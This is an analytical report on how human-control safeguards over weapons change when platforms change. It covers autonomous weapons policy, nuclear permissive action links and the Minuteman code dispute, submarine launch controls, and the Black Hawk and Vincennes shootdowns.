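# How Safeguards for Human Control of Weapons and AI Hold Up When the Platform Changes

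## What a human-control safeguard takes for granted

A human-control safeguard is a rule, device or procedure that keeps a person in control of a decision to use force or of another high-stakes action. Examples include a lock that stops a bomber crew from arming a nuclear weapon without a code from higher command, a rule that an officer must approve each shot, and a contract clause that forbids an armed force from letting an AI model pick targets. People design such safeguards for a particular deployment configuration, which consists of the platform, crew, communications, mission and surroundings. The platform is the aircraft, ship, vehicle, satellite or computer system that carries the weapon or runs the model. The configuration often changes while the safeguard formally remains in place, and this report examines what then happens to human control.

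When a salvo of missiles is heading for a warship, the captain may switch the ship's guns and interceptors to automatic, so that they fire at whatever is coming in without waiting for approval. Since 2012, US policy has exempted this kind of onboard defence from the special senior review that most other autonomous weapons need. This makes sense because missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot, and the people who turn the system on are aboard the ship under attack. They can see the fishing boats nearby, they know which friendly helicopter is due back, and they can switch the system off from the same room.

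Now keep the ship, the guns and the rule, and take the crew off. An operator ashore turns the system on through a satellite link. Not a word of the rule needs to change, since somebody still activates the defence and somebody can still, on paper, stop it. But that person sees only what the sensors transmit, may lose the link in the minute that matters, may be minding several other vessels, and will not drown if the judgement is wrong. The automatic fire now protects a hull and no lives. Such vessels are on order or in development. The Pentagon is reportedly working on armed autonomous jet skis under the name Project Whiplash, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), and in July 2026 the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* put unmanned surface vessels, with some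 exceptions, under a single manager. (The Department of Defense has styled itself the Department of War since 2025.)

### The parts of a safeguard

A human-control safeguard includes a written rule that sets out who may decide what. It also includes a person who has the authority to decide and should have the training, and equipment that lets that person act, such as a display, a radio link, a key or a stop button. The safeguard also depends on conditions that nobody wrote down because they could be taken for granted when the rule was new.

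Time is the most obvious of these conditions. Suppose a system fires *t* seconds after it shows a target, and the supervisor needs *r* seconds to notice, judge and press the button. The supervisor can veto the shot only if *t* is larger than *r*. Faster missiles or faster software shorten *t*, which can eventually remove the supervisor's control even though the rule, the officer and the button are still in place. In its automatic mode, the Patriot air defence missile can leave its crew only seconds to intervene.

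Human approval also requires a data link between the operator and the weapon. Just Security recounts the dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone whose maker, STM, says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report on the war in Libya described the drone's use against supply convoys and retreating fighters with no data connection between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that it had operated as a fully autonomous weapon, which STM disputes. STM's statement and the analysts' conclusion could both be accurate if the first describes the drone with a data link and the second describes it without one.

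A human-control safeguard also relies on the operator knowing the surroundings. A crew learns about them by being there, but a remote operator knows only what the installed sensors pick up. Personal risk matters too, because people in danger have a strong claim to automatic protection but also have their own reasons to fear a mistake. A rule that requires approval for each attack relies on few attacks happening at once. If an operator gives each decision thirty seconds and twenty drones find targets in the same minute, eighteen of them must wait, or the operator must start approving attacks without looking. Anduril advertises teams of autonomous systems under a single human operator, so this situation is plausible.

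Once drafters notice a condition that a safeguard depends on, they can write it into the rule. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, did this for the radio link. It required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms would not choose new targets by themselves if they lost communications.

### Loops and degrees of autonomy

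Two phrases dominate public discussion of human control. A human *in* the loop must approve each engagement before it happens, while a human *on* the loop supervises a system that acts unless they stop it.

US policy uses different categories. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current published text of the directive, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system whose operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Because the definition includes this time condition, a weapon too quick for its supervisor arguably falls outside the category. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets,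 that an operator has selected. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous and "on the loop" to operator-supervised.

The match is only rough, because a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank targets and time the shot on its own, so long as the operator keeps the choice of target. Even a homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow tactics that make it likely the seeker will find only the chosen target when it turns on. The category therefore depends on how people use the missile. In a crowded strait, the tactics may no longer meet that condition, even though the missile and its seeker are the same.

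An operator's selection of a target can also become outdated. The directive allows an operator to select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as one model of tank. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The definition doesn't specify whether the drones may then hunt them one by one.

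A weapon's category can depend on how it is operated as well as on its hardware. Anduril's Altius drone can run a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target. That procedure makes a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous in use, and a change of procedure could reverse this without any change to the drone. By contrast, the Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, circles for up to nine hours, waits for a radar signal that matches its library, and attacks the source without anyone's approval.

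Even soldiers can get the policy wrong. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. Gregory Allen pointed out in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) that no such requirement existed. The phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in the directive, which demanded "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, for most autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials. Showing that a safeguard has weakened therefore requires starting from its text, because the stricter rule people remember may never have existed.

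### Five outcomes

When the configuration changes, a safeguard can meet one of five fates. Each needs its own kind of proof.

| Outcome | What happens | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | Officials openly loosen the text or the setting | Two dated versions, the later of which permits something that the earlier one forbade |
| Reinterpreted | The text stays the same, but people read it to require less or to cover fewer cases | The unchanged text, and a legal opinion, briefing or statement with the narrower reading |
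| Bypassed | The safeguard stays in force, but the new arrangement no longer passes through it | An account of how decisions really travel, which shows that they miss the checkpoint |
| Carried over unchanged | People keep the safeguard as it was although something it depended on has gone | Proof that the condition once held and has lapsed, and that nobody amended the rule |
| Rebuilt | Designers remake the safeguard for the new configuration | A new device or procedure that does the work of the lost condition |

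New wording does not by itself prove that a safeguard has been relaxed. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2023 directive dropped the word "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon, but the glossary defines an operator as "a person". The outcomes can also overlap, because most weapons are subject to several safeguards and each safeguard may have a different outcome.

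### The Black Hawk shootdown

All five appear in a single accident. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Both flights belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which protected Kurdish refugees and kept Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel. The weather was clear, and the crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft, was controlling all four aircraft. One official familiar with the inquiries counted more than 130 mistakes. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*, by Nancy Leveson, Polly Allen and Margaret-Anne Storey, gives the fullest short account of how the safeguards failed.

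Fighters had to sweep the zone before any allied aircraft entered, but officials had *relaxed* this rule for helicopters bound for Zakhu, a town just inside the border, without telling the fighter pilots. AWACS controllers were supposed to pass each aircraft from an en-route controller to a zone controller at the boundary. They left helicopters with the en-route controller, probably because the helicopters seldom went far in and two handovers seemed a waste of effort, so the flights *bypassed* the one person responsible for the zone. The rules of engagement required a pilot who met an unidentified aircraft to report it to a commander aboard the AWACS and wait for approval. Briefings had condensed these rules, and some pilots *reinterpreted* them as leaving the decision to the pilot if a threat was imminent. The operation's plan was *carried over unchanged* after the mission changed in September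 1991, although a reorganisation had abolished the post that linked the Army and Air Force staffs.

That day, the Black Hawks flew deep into the zone. They carried extra fuel tanks that appeared in none of the lead F-15 pilot's training pictures, and he mistook them for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew. He asked his wingman to confirm, and the wingman answered "tally two". The wingman later testified that he meant only that he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot did not wait for the commander on the AWACS, and both pilots fired. Afterwards the services rebuilt part of the system, adding new radios for the Black Hawks and new training in visual recognition.

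### Drift and asynchronous evolution

Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour who had been a victim of friendly fire, based a theory on this accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He called it practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". People who do a job every day find a shortcut, and when it causes no harm they keep using it until it becomes normal practice. Newcomers then learn the shortcut without noticing that a rule is missing. The theory predicts that the gap between practice and procedure will widen over time, even if nobody buys new equipment, and will stay harmless until a day that differs from the usual run. The missing handovers fit this theory well, because they did no harm while the helicopters stayed near the border.

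Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, puts more weight on asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. The Air Force had fitted its fighters with anti-jamming radios, but the Army's Black Hawk helicopters had none. To talk to them, an F-15 pilot would have had to switch the new radio to its plain mode, but the order listing the aircraft that required this left out the Black Hawks. Engineers know the same pattern from the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight in 1996. It kept guidance software from Ariane 4 but flew a different trajectory. The theory predicts trouble as soon as the change takes effect, without discipline slackening first, and most of all where separately managed parts meet. This can happen even when everyone follows the rules, since an F-15 pilot who followed the radio instructions exactly still could not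 have spoken to the helicopters.

Investigators look for drift by comparing what people do with what the manual prescribes, and for asynchronous evolution by comparing the manual with the equipment and the mission. In the second case, they may find that stricter obedience to the manual would have made no difference. The two theories are compatible, and Leveson and colleagues use local adaptation in their own explanation. On one point they even find more of it than Snook does. Snook traced the missed handover to a broken computer terminal that disturbed communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues reply that controllers kept helicopters with the en-route desk even when the two sat side by side. When a weapon moves to a new platform, asynchronous evolution is the more natural first guess, because practice on a platform like the crewless ship in the opening example has had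 no time to drift.

### Adaptation or erosion

Many safety researchers would object to treating any of this as decay, because written procedures never cover everything and people who apply a rule sensibly to new equipment are doing their job. The explainer *Rasmussen and practical drift* collects the main objections. Sidney Dekker argues that departures from procedure may be just as common before safe outcomes as before accidents, and that investigators, who already know the outcome, pick out the departures and call them causes. Erik Hollnagel holds that variation in how people work is usually a "drift to success", in which people gradually learn to cope. Snook himself titled part of his conclusion "On Practical Drift: Or Is It Sailing?"

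The 1994 case partly supports the objectors. The head of an F-16 squadron had made a point of getting the Black Hawks' flight schedules because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet them. The F-15 squadron, which never flew such low missions, did not routinely get the schedules. More local initiative would have helped here. Leaving a rule unchanged is not the cautious choice either, since an unchanged rule can fail as completely as a loosened one.

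A change to a safeguard counts as adaptation if the safeguard still serves its purpose and someone has checked that it does, however much of the old rule is gone. If the purpose is no longer served and nobody checked, the safeguard has eroded, even if its wording is unchanged. If the purpose is still served but nobody checked, that is luck so far. If officials checked, found that the purpose would suffer, and went ahead anyway, they made a decision they can be held accountable for, which differs from erosion and may be worse.

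The exception to the fighter sweep fails on both counts. The sweep was meant to ensure that fighter pilots would not meet friendly aircraft they didn't know about, and the exception allowed such aircraft into the zone without the pilots' knowledge. The helicopters' radio frequency is harder to judge. Somebody had considered it, because staff had briefed the operation's commander that the Black Hawks would stay on the en-route frequency as a safety measure, given their older radios, but nobody had compared this measure with the F-15s' instructions.

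That case shows that a check has to cover the configuration in which the safeguard must work. The commander's check did not include the F-15s. He often flew as a passenger on the Black Hawks, and it seemed to him that the AWACS was following them well. He also flew F-16s, saw the helicopter schedules at that squadron's briefings, and assumed that every squadron received them.

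## Nuclear weapons: custody, locks and the two-person rule, 1950s to 1990s

Like the planners of Provide Comfort, the officials responsible for US nuclear weapons in Europe kept relying on a safeguard after the arrangement it was designed for had changed. The Atomic Energy Act forbade the United States to transfer possession of its nuclear weapons to another country. When Congress amended the Act in 1958 to allow closer cooperation with allies, it expected the ally to own the aircraft or missile while Americans guarded the warhead separately. To use a warhead without permission, an ally would have had to overpower the guards, move the warhead and fit it to the aircraft or missile, which would have taken time and been hard to hide.

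In December 1957, NATO's heads of government decided to set up stocks of warheads under US control. *State Department Role in Atomic Weapon Stockpile Custodial Arrangements*, an internal paper, noted that the resulting agreements to put warheads on allied soil neither defined nor implied how that control would work. A typical clause made the United States responsible for custody and committed it to assigning personnel.

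### Custody on the runway

NATO planners feared that a surprise attack would destroy their aircraft on the ground, so they put some on quick-reaction alert. These aircraft stood by the runway with nuclear bombs already loaded, which meant the warheads were no longer kept apart from the aircraft. On allied bases, the pilots were allied officers.

In November and December 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, inspected 15 nuclear installations in eight countries. Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist from Los Alamos, went with them as a consultant. The best-known story from the trip appears in *Greetings from Los Alamos*, a blog post by the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis. On an airfield in Germany, the only sign of US control over a loaded aircraft was an 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine. Agnew asked the sentry what he would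 do if the pilot tried to take off without authority. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb. According to the account Lewis quotes, "the exact details are hazy".

The official record is less vivid but supports the main point. At a secret meeting in September 1962, recorded in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962), chairman Chet Holifield told General Lyman Lemnitzer, the outgoing head of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the United States had kept "technical custody" but "very little real custody". One base depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. Holifield also pointed out that the Act never used the word "custody", only "transfer" and "possession", and he objected to "pretending an obsolete concept exists when conditions have changed". Senator Wallace Bennett, who had been on the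 inspection, feared that local pressures could gradually weaken the arrangement until it existed almost only on paper. Scott Snook later called that kind of process practical drift.

In this report's terms, defence officials had *reinterpreted* the law. Its text still forbade transferring possession, but they now held that a lone American beside a loaded allied aircraft was enough to comply. The change also counts as erosion, because the rule existed to stop an ally from using a weapon on its own, and a rifleman could not be relied on to stop a jet. The military's own review missed the problem. A 1961 Joint Chiefs paper found custody satisfactory, according to National Security Archive notes reprinted by OpEd News. John Pender, a State Department lawyer who read the paper, was left feeling that units in the field would use their weapons when they saw fit, without waiting for the president.

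### Permissive action links

Agnew suggested an electronic lock with its master control in American hands, to guard against seizure or what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt". President Kennedy halted the dispersal of weapons to allied forces after reading the committee's report. According to the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), officials told the committee in May 1962 that he had decided to resume the dispersal. Five weeks later Kennedy signed *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which ordered locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands. The devices became known as permissive action links, or PALs.

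Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described the first hardware in a paper attached to the order. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electro-mechanical lock that kept the weapon inoperable until the lock received a preset number. Bombs that engineers could not easily refit would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. The plugs for those bombs, and for short-range missiles and 8-inch shells, would go in safes built to destroy themselves if someone tampered with them. Wiesner had no solution for the Davy Crockett, a small battlefield missile that troops might carry close to the front.

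The procedure itself is simple:

1. A headquarters above the unit holds the number, and the weapon stays locked even when it is loaded on an aircraft.
2. When the president authorises its use, the headquarters sends the number along with the order.
3. The American custodian passes on or enters the number, and the crew can then arm the weapon in the normal way.

A pilot who took off without the code to unlock the bomb could not set off a nuclear explosion by any normal procedure. The early electro-mechanical locks used a four-digit code, which allows 10,000 combinations. Someone entering one every ten seconds could try them all in about 28 hours, so later designs used longer codes and disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

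Wiesner believed the locks would stop a psychotic individual and deter troops from unauthorised use in a crisis, but could not guarantee that a weapon would stay useless to a foreign power that had seized it and had time to work around the lock. That would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with it. Pender had similarly objected the year before that a lock would not prevent seizure, although it would remove most of the reason for it.

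Kennedy chose the broadest of Wiesner's five options, at about $23 million. The cheapest, at about $3 million, would have limited the programme to allied forces, covering only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the allied aircraft on alert. The broadest also covered American units in NATO and even naval attack aircraft on carriers in European waters, which was more than the committee wanted. Holifield saw no need for locks on weapons "completely in our own hands", and he suspected that the president's advisers cared too much about treating every ally alike. Lemnitzer feared that American troops would find their weapons "inoperative" because a nuclear strike had destroyed the headquarters that held the unlocking code. Both men assumed that weapons in American custody were safe. *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, a memorandum that Secretary of State Dean Rusk sent Kennedy in 1961, reported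 a task force's similar finding that weapons earmarked for US forces were adequately protected against seizure. But seizure was only one of the dangers on Wiesner's list. A general who had served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, later admitted he had worried that Power was unstable and had the means to launch the force.

Wiesner's paper of May 1962 had already addressed the worry that Lemnitzer raised that September. It noted that any level of command could hold the number that opened the lock, even the custodian with the unit, and that releasing it to the custodian would restore the old state of readiness. This made the lock easier for the military to accept, but it also meant that the people beside a locked weapon could have everything they needed to open it. An inventory of locks is therefore little evidence of control unless it also records who holds the numbers.

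The alert aircraft stayed. A 1965 newspaper report, *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, described American weapons mounted on German F-104s on quick-reaction alert, but a locked bomb now needed a code that the pilot did not have. The safeguard in NATO custody had therefore failed and been rebuilt, with the lock partly replacing the protection that separate storage had provided. The rebuilding was slow. In 1974, during a clash between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the US defence secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no PAL, and the services needed two more years to finish installing them.

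### Bombers and the Minuteman code

Strategic bombers needed a different arrangement because commanders might want them in the air, out of danger, before the president had made a decision. Designers therefore added a second kind of lock to the aircraft, which moved the external check on the crew from the bomb to the plane. On a B-1 bomber on alert, the crew unlocked the PALs in the weapons before take-off, but a coded switch on the aircraft prevented the release of an armed weapon until an authorisation code arrived by radio.

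Minuteman missiles stood in silos on American soil, so the case for locking them rested only on concerns about American officers. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision until a feasibility report was ready. What happened next has long been disputed. According to the National Park Service, Bruce Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974 and worked as a Minuteman launch officer. In a passage quoted in the forum post *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*, he later wrote that Strategic Air Command had "quietly decided" to set the locks to all zeros to get around them. When the House Armed Services Committee asked about this, the Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

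Blair (2015) answered with extracts from the Air Force's own documents. The 1973 operating manual shows a panel with eight thumbwheels, which crews were told would normally be set to 00000000. The launch checklist had a crew member turn a switch to "enable" but included no step for dialling in a number. The 1978 manual added that step. According to Strategic Air Command's history of 1977, the change was meant to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centre and sending it to crews in the launch order.

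These extracts support Blair on the main issue. Until 1977, a Minuteman crew needed no number from outside to enable its missiles. The Air Force's denial could still be literally true, because the 1973 manual also refers to a "secure code" that the switch passed on to the next panel. The zeros may have been the resting position of the dials, with the real enabling code stored in the equipment. The extracts do not establish a motive. If the Pentagon ordered a lock and Strategic Air Command set it to need no outside number, the command *bypassed* the safeguard. But the Pentagon may never have required an outside code, in which case Minuteman went without one for 15 years and there was nothing to bypass.

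Strategic Air Command made the change in 1977 because it wanted fewer missile crews. The remaining crews would work more frequent shifts, and the command proposed to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. This conflicted with the two-person rule, which requires two qualified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its controls. Blair says that crews had been napping for years in violation of the rule and that the Air Force ignored it. The command now relaxed the rule openly and used the locks to replace the protection it had given, since an officer awake alone would not have the unlock code. In a letter published in the Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide*, Rear Admiral Holland also linked the Minuteman locks to smaller crews, but he meant an earlier cut, from four men in a Titan launch centre to two for Minuteman. He had heard the reasoning only years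 afterwards.

This is adaptation in the sense described earlier. The rule was meant to stop one person from launching a missile, and the engineers looked for another way to prevent that while one officer slept. Current procedure uses both protections. Air Force Global Strike Command describes a code that enables the missile, followed by "launch votes" from a two-person crew.

### Submarines

The Navy resisted coded locks the longest. A missile submarine survives by hiding, and its own transmissions could give away its position. In the Second World War, German U-boats used their radios so much that the Allies could locate them and steer convoys around them (U.S. Naval Institute, 1988). Receiving messages is also hard, because seawater blocks most radio frequencies. Lewis (2006), drawing on a book by Douglas Waller, describes an extremely low frequency system so slow that its messages consisted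 of three letters, which the crew looked up in a codebook. Often the letters meant only that the submarine should come nearer the surface to receive a longer message.

A lock on a submarine's missiles could therefore disable them when the president needed them. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* sets the standard that a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and must never detonate otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the conflict between these demands the always/never dilemma. The Navy gave more weight to ensuring that its missiles would work when authorised, and relied on its crews to prevent unauthorised detonation.

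In the late 1980s, John Weinstein, writing for the Naval Submarine League, quoted Navy memos describing its launch procedures. Only a two-man team could get at the keys to the missile fire control system, only the captain had the keys to the launchers, and only the weapons officer controlled the firing key. The captain, the executive officer and a two-man team each checked the launch order independently. The captain and the executive officer both had to authorise the launch, and the captain could stop it at any point. The Navy concluded that an unauthorised launch would need too many accomplices.

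The critics worried that all those people were on the same boat. Jerry Miller, who opposed locks, described their argument in a late-1980s article, also for the Naval Submarine League. The critics imagined a captain launching his missiles with his crew's help, and they wanted civilian authorities ashore to hold something the crew needed to launch. A conference at Harvard discussed the idea in February 1986. Miller replied that the critics did not understand the "special trust and confidence" placed in officers, and that locks might make the missiles less reliable and so weaken deterrence.

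The Navy's claim that submarines are hard to reach fits badly with Weinstein's insistence that a launch order from Washington would reach them and that communications with boats on alert had been "virtually unbroken" for two decades. If the order was sure to arrive, it could also carry the number to open the lock. Wiesner had written in 1962 that a lock should be workable wherever commanders could send a "go code", which any control presumably required anyway. And a crew that received no order had no authority to fire, with or without a lock. The reliability objection is strongest where an order gets through but the number is garbled or wrong, or where the lock itself fails. Those risks are real, but much narrower than the Navy's general claim.

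The Navy's position changed with the end of the Cold War. In 1992, a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, reviewed nuclear fail-safe measures for the Pentagon, including coded devices for sea-based weapons. Much of its report remains classified. The Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Press Release, September 22, 1994* (1994) recommended coded devices for all nuclear weapon systems, "including submarines", by 1997. Defense Secretary William Perry attributed the wider changes in nuclear posture to the new political situation and the smaller role of nuclear weapons. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), secondary sources say the work was completed in 1996 or 1997.

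The new control seems to act on the launch keys. According to Lewis, the launch order contains the combination to a safe that holds them. A crew with tools and weeks at sea could probably break into the safe eventually, but the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines use control as measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorised use, so delay is enough. The Navy rebuilt its safeguard after the political situation around the submarines changed, without any publicly known failure to prompt it. It is unknown whether Britain did the same. When Lord Kennet asked in 1995 whether the American-made Trident missiles on British submarines would have coded devices, the government declined to comment in detail (Hansard, 1995).

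### The two-person rule without a crew

The two-person rule works only if both people are in the same place and awake, and each knows the procedure well enough to recognise a wrong step by the other. The controls must be too far apart for one person to work them all, and either person must be able to refuse. The rule also depends on the two not conspiring, so the services screen them beforehand.

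Russia's Poseidon, which Vladimir Putin presented in 2018, is a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean after a submarine releases it. Like a ballistic missile, it has no crew, and the two-person rule has only ever governed what happens before launch. But a ballistic missile reaches its target in about half an hour, while a torpedo covering 8,000 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour would need more than three days. In that time, a government could agree a ceasefire or discover that the warning it acted on was false.

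The Minuteman change of 1977 is a partial model for the Poseidon torpedo. A coded lock can replace the second person as a barrier to one person acting without authorization, so a Poseidon could require a code from Moscow before its warhead would arm. But the lock would verify only the code, so it could not replace the second person's judgement about whether the order makes sense. On a crewed submarine, an officer who has doubts can stop the procedure. If Russia relies only on the crew that releases the torpedo, it has *carried over unchanged* a rule made for weapons that arrive within the hour. Little is public about what Russia does.

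Controlling the torpedo after launch would require a signal that can reach it under water. Kirkpatrick's committee studied a related idea for American missiles and bombs, and the options it considered for destroying weapons after launch included "active enable" and "active destruct". The names suggest that the first keeps a weapon harmless until a signal arrives and the second destroys it on command. For a torpedo days from its target, designers would have to decide what the warhead does when it receives no signal. An enemy could disarm a warhead that needs a signal to arm by destroying the transmitters, but if the warhead arms by default, losing the transmitters would leave nobody able to stop it.

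## Automated air defence: Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot in new settings

An air-defence crew may have a minute or only a few seconds to respond, whereas a torpedo that takes three days to cross an ocean leaves time to reconsider. Engineers have therefore given computers more and more of the work of air defence since the 1970s. The remaining safeguards are mostly settings and rules that determine what the computer may do by itself, what counts as a threat and when the crew may fire.

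### From detection to firing

A radar detects an object and measures its position repeatedly, and a computer joins the measurements into a track with a number, course, speed and altitude. The computer then classifies the track. An object that is very fast and falling steeply fits the profile of a ballistic missile, while a slower one in level flight fits that of an aircraft. The system also sends out a coded radio query, known as IFF ("identification friend or foe"), which a transponder on a cooperating aircraft answers automatically. Any aircraft may answer in Mode III, which civil air traffic control also uses. Mode II is military, and airliners do not normally carry it. Mode IV is encrypted, so only a friendly military aircraft can give the right reply. The lack of a reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken. Finally, the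 system ranks the threats, assigns a weapon and calculates when to fire.

In manual operation, people do most of this themselves. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has studied the US Army's Patriot missile system for more than 35 years, describes two more automated modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects, but an operator must authorise firing. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised weapon in the Pentagon's terms. In both modes, the operator starts from the computer's classification, so someone who approves a shot because the screen shows a missile symbol has not confirmed that the object is a missile.

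### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The US Navy built its Aegis combat system, which connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles, to fight off mass attacks on the open ocean. In that setting, long-range radar gives the crew time to study whatever is approaching. In 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the United States began escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. Aegis cruisers were its best defence against Iran's coastal Silkworm missiles, so the Navy sent them into a narrow sea where commercial air routes covered at least half of the navigable water.

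After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly hit USS Stark in May 1987, commanders also received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to wait to be shot at. The regional task force told its ships to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The Navy had relaxed its safeguards against firing, even though the region had far more innocent aircraft than the open ocean.

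USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, left for the Gulf at short notice in April 1988 and missed two exercises that ships normally completed first. On the way, the crew practised against 17 attacking aircraft amid other traffic, but they told friend from foe mainly by Mode IV, a military identification signal that airliners don't send. On 3 July, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The fullest account is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), for which Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

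At 10:13 local time, Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery opened fire on Iranian gunboats. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. An operator on Vincennes gave it the standard label for tracks from Iran. The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule but found no match. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the failed match partly to the darkness in the ship's combat information centre, a time-zone difference and the flight's delay.

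At about 10:20, the supervisor reported a Mode II reply with a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The tapes show that the airliner sent only a Mode III code. The supervisor's display picked up replies from a zone that he had to move by hand, and he had left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far along the surface, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft parked at the airfield. Another operator then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens. From then on, the screens showed the crew's mistaken identification, so the error can't be explained simply as people misreading a correct display.

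Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between hearing of the threat and deciding to fire. He got permission to shoot once the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but held off when it reached that distance. An officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, throwing books and equipment across the room. As the aircraft came within 15 miles, a petty officer began to report that it was descending. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05.

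| | Ship's data tapes | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III only, with a code from air traffic control | Mode II, with a code linked to F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, and above 12,000 feet when Rogers turned the key | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 to 450 knots |
| Route | Inside its airway, three to four miles from the centre line | Turning out of its route to attack |

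The airliner passed through 7,800 feet about half a minute after the first missile hit it, which may explain what one witness remembered but not the reports before the launch. The investigators suggested that the petty officer might have read out the range, which was falling, and that others mistook it for altitude. After consulting a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, they also concluded that he had probably fitted the data to an attack he already expected. They called this "scenario fulfillment".

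The equipment may have added to the confusion. The ship's computer first gave the airliner the number 4474, then changed it to 4131 to match a report from another American ship, USS Sides. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester reported a friendly strike aircraft, at least 100 miles away, as number 4474. An operator on Vincennes called up that number for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots, close to the wrong speed that crew members later gave for the airliner. Fogarty's team ruled out a mix-up because no other aircraft had been using 4131, but somebody could still have been looking at 4474, although the similar speeds may be a coincidence. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes as one of four cases for a theory that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents.

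The large screens could not show altitude, so an officer had to read it from a small panel of text on his own console. Rogers's adviser on air threats had such a panel in front of him but passed on the petty officer's reports without looking at it. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", he testified, explaining that he had worked with them and found them reliable.

Fogarty's team concluded that Rogers had acted prudently given what he knew, but that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. His superiors disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He argued that an attacker could climb, use a civilian transponder code or hide in an airway, and that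 Rogers had every right to suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise". Crowe's argument is sound as far as it goes, but if altitude, code and route could not clear an airliner from Bandar Abbas, its pilot had almost no way to show that it was harmless except by answering the radio.

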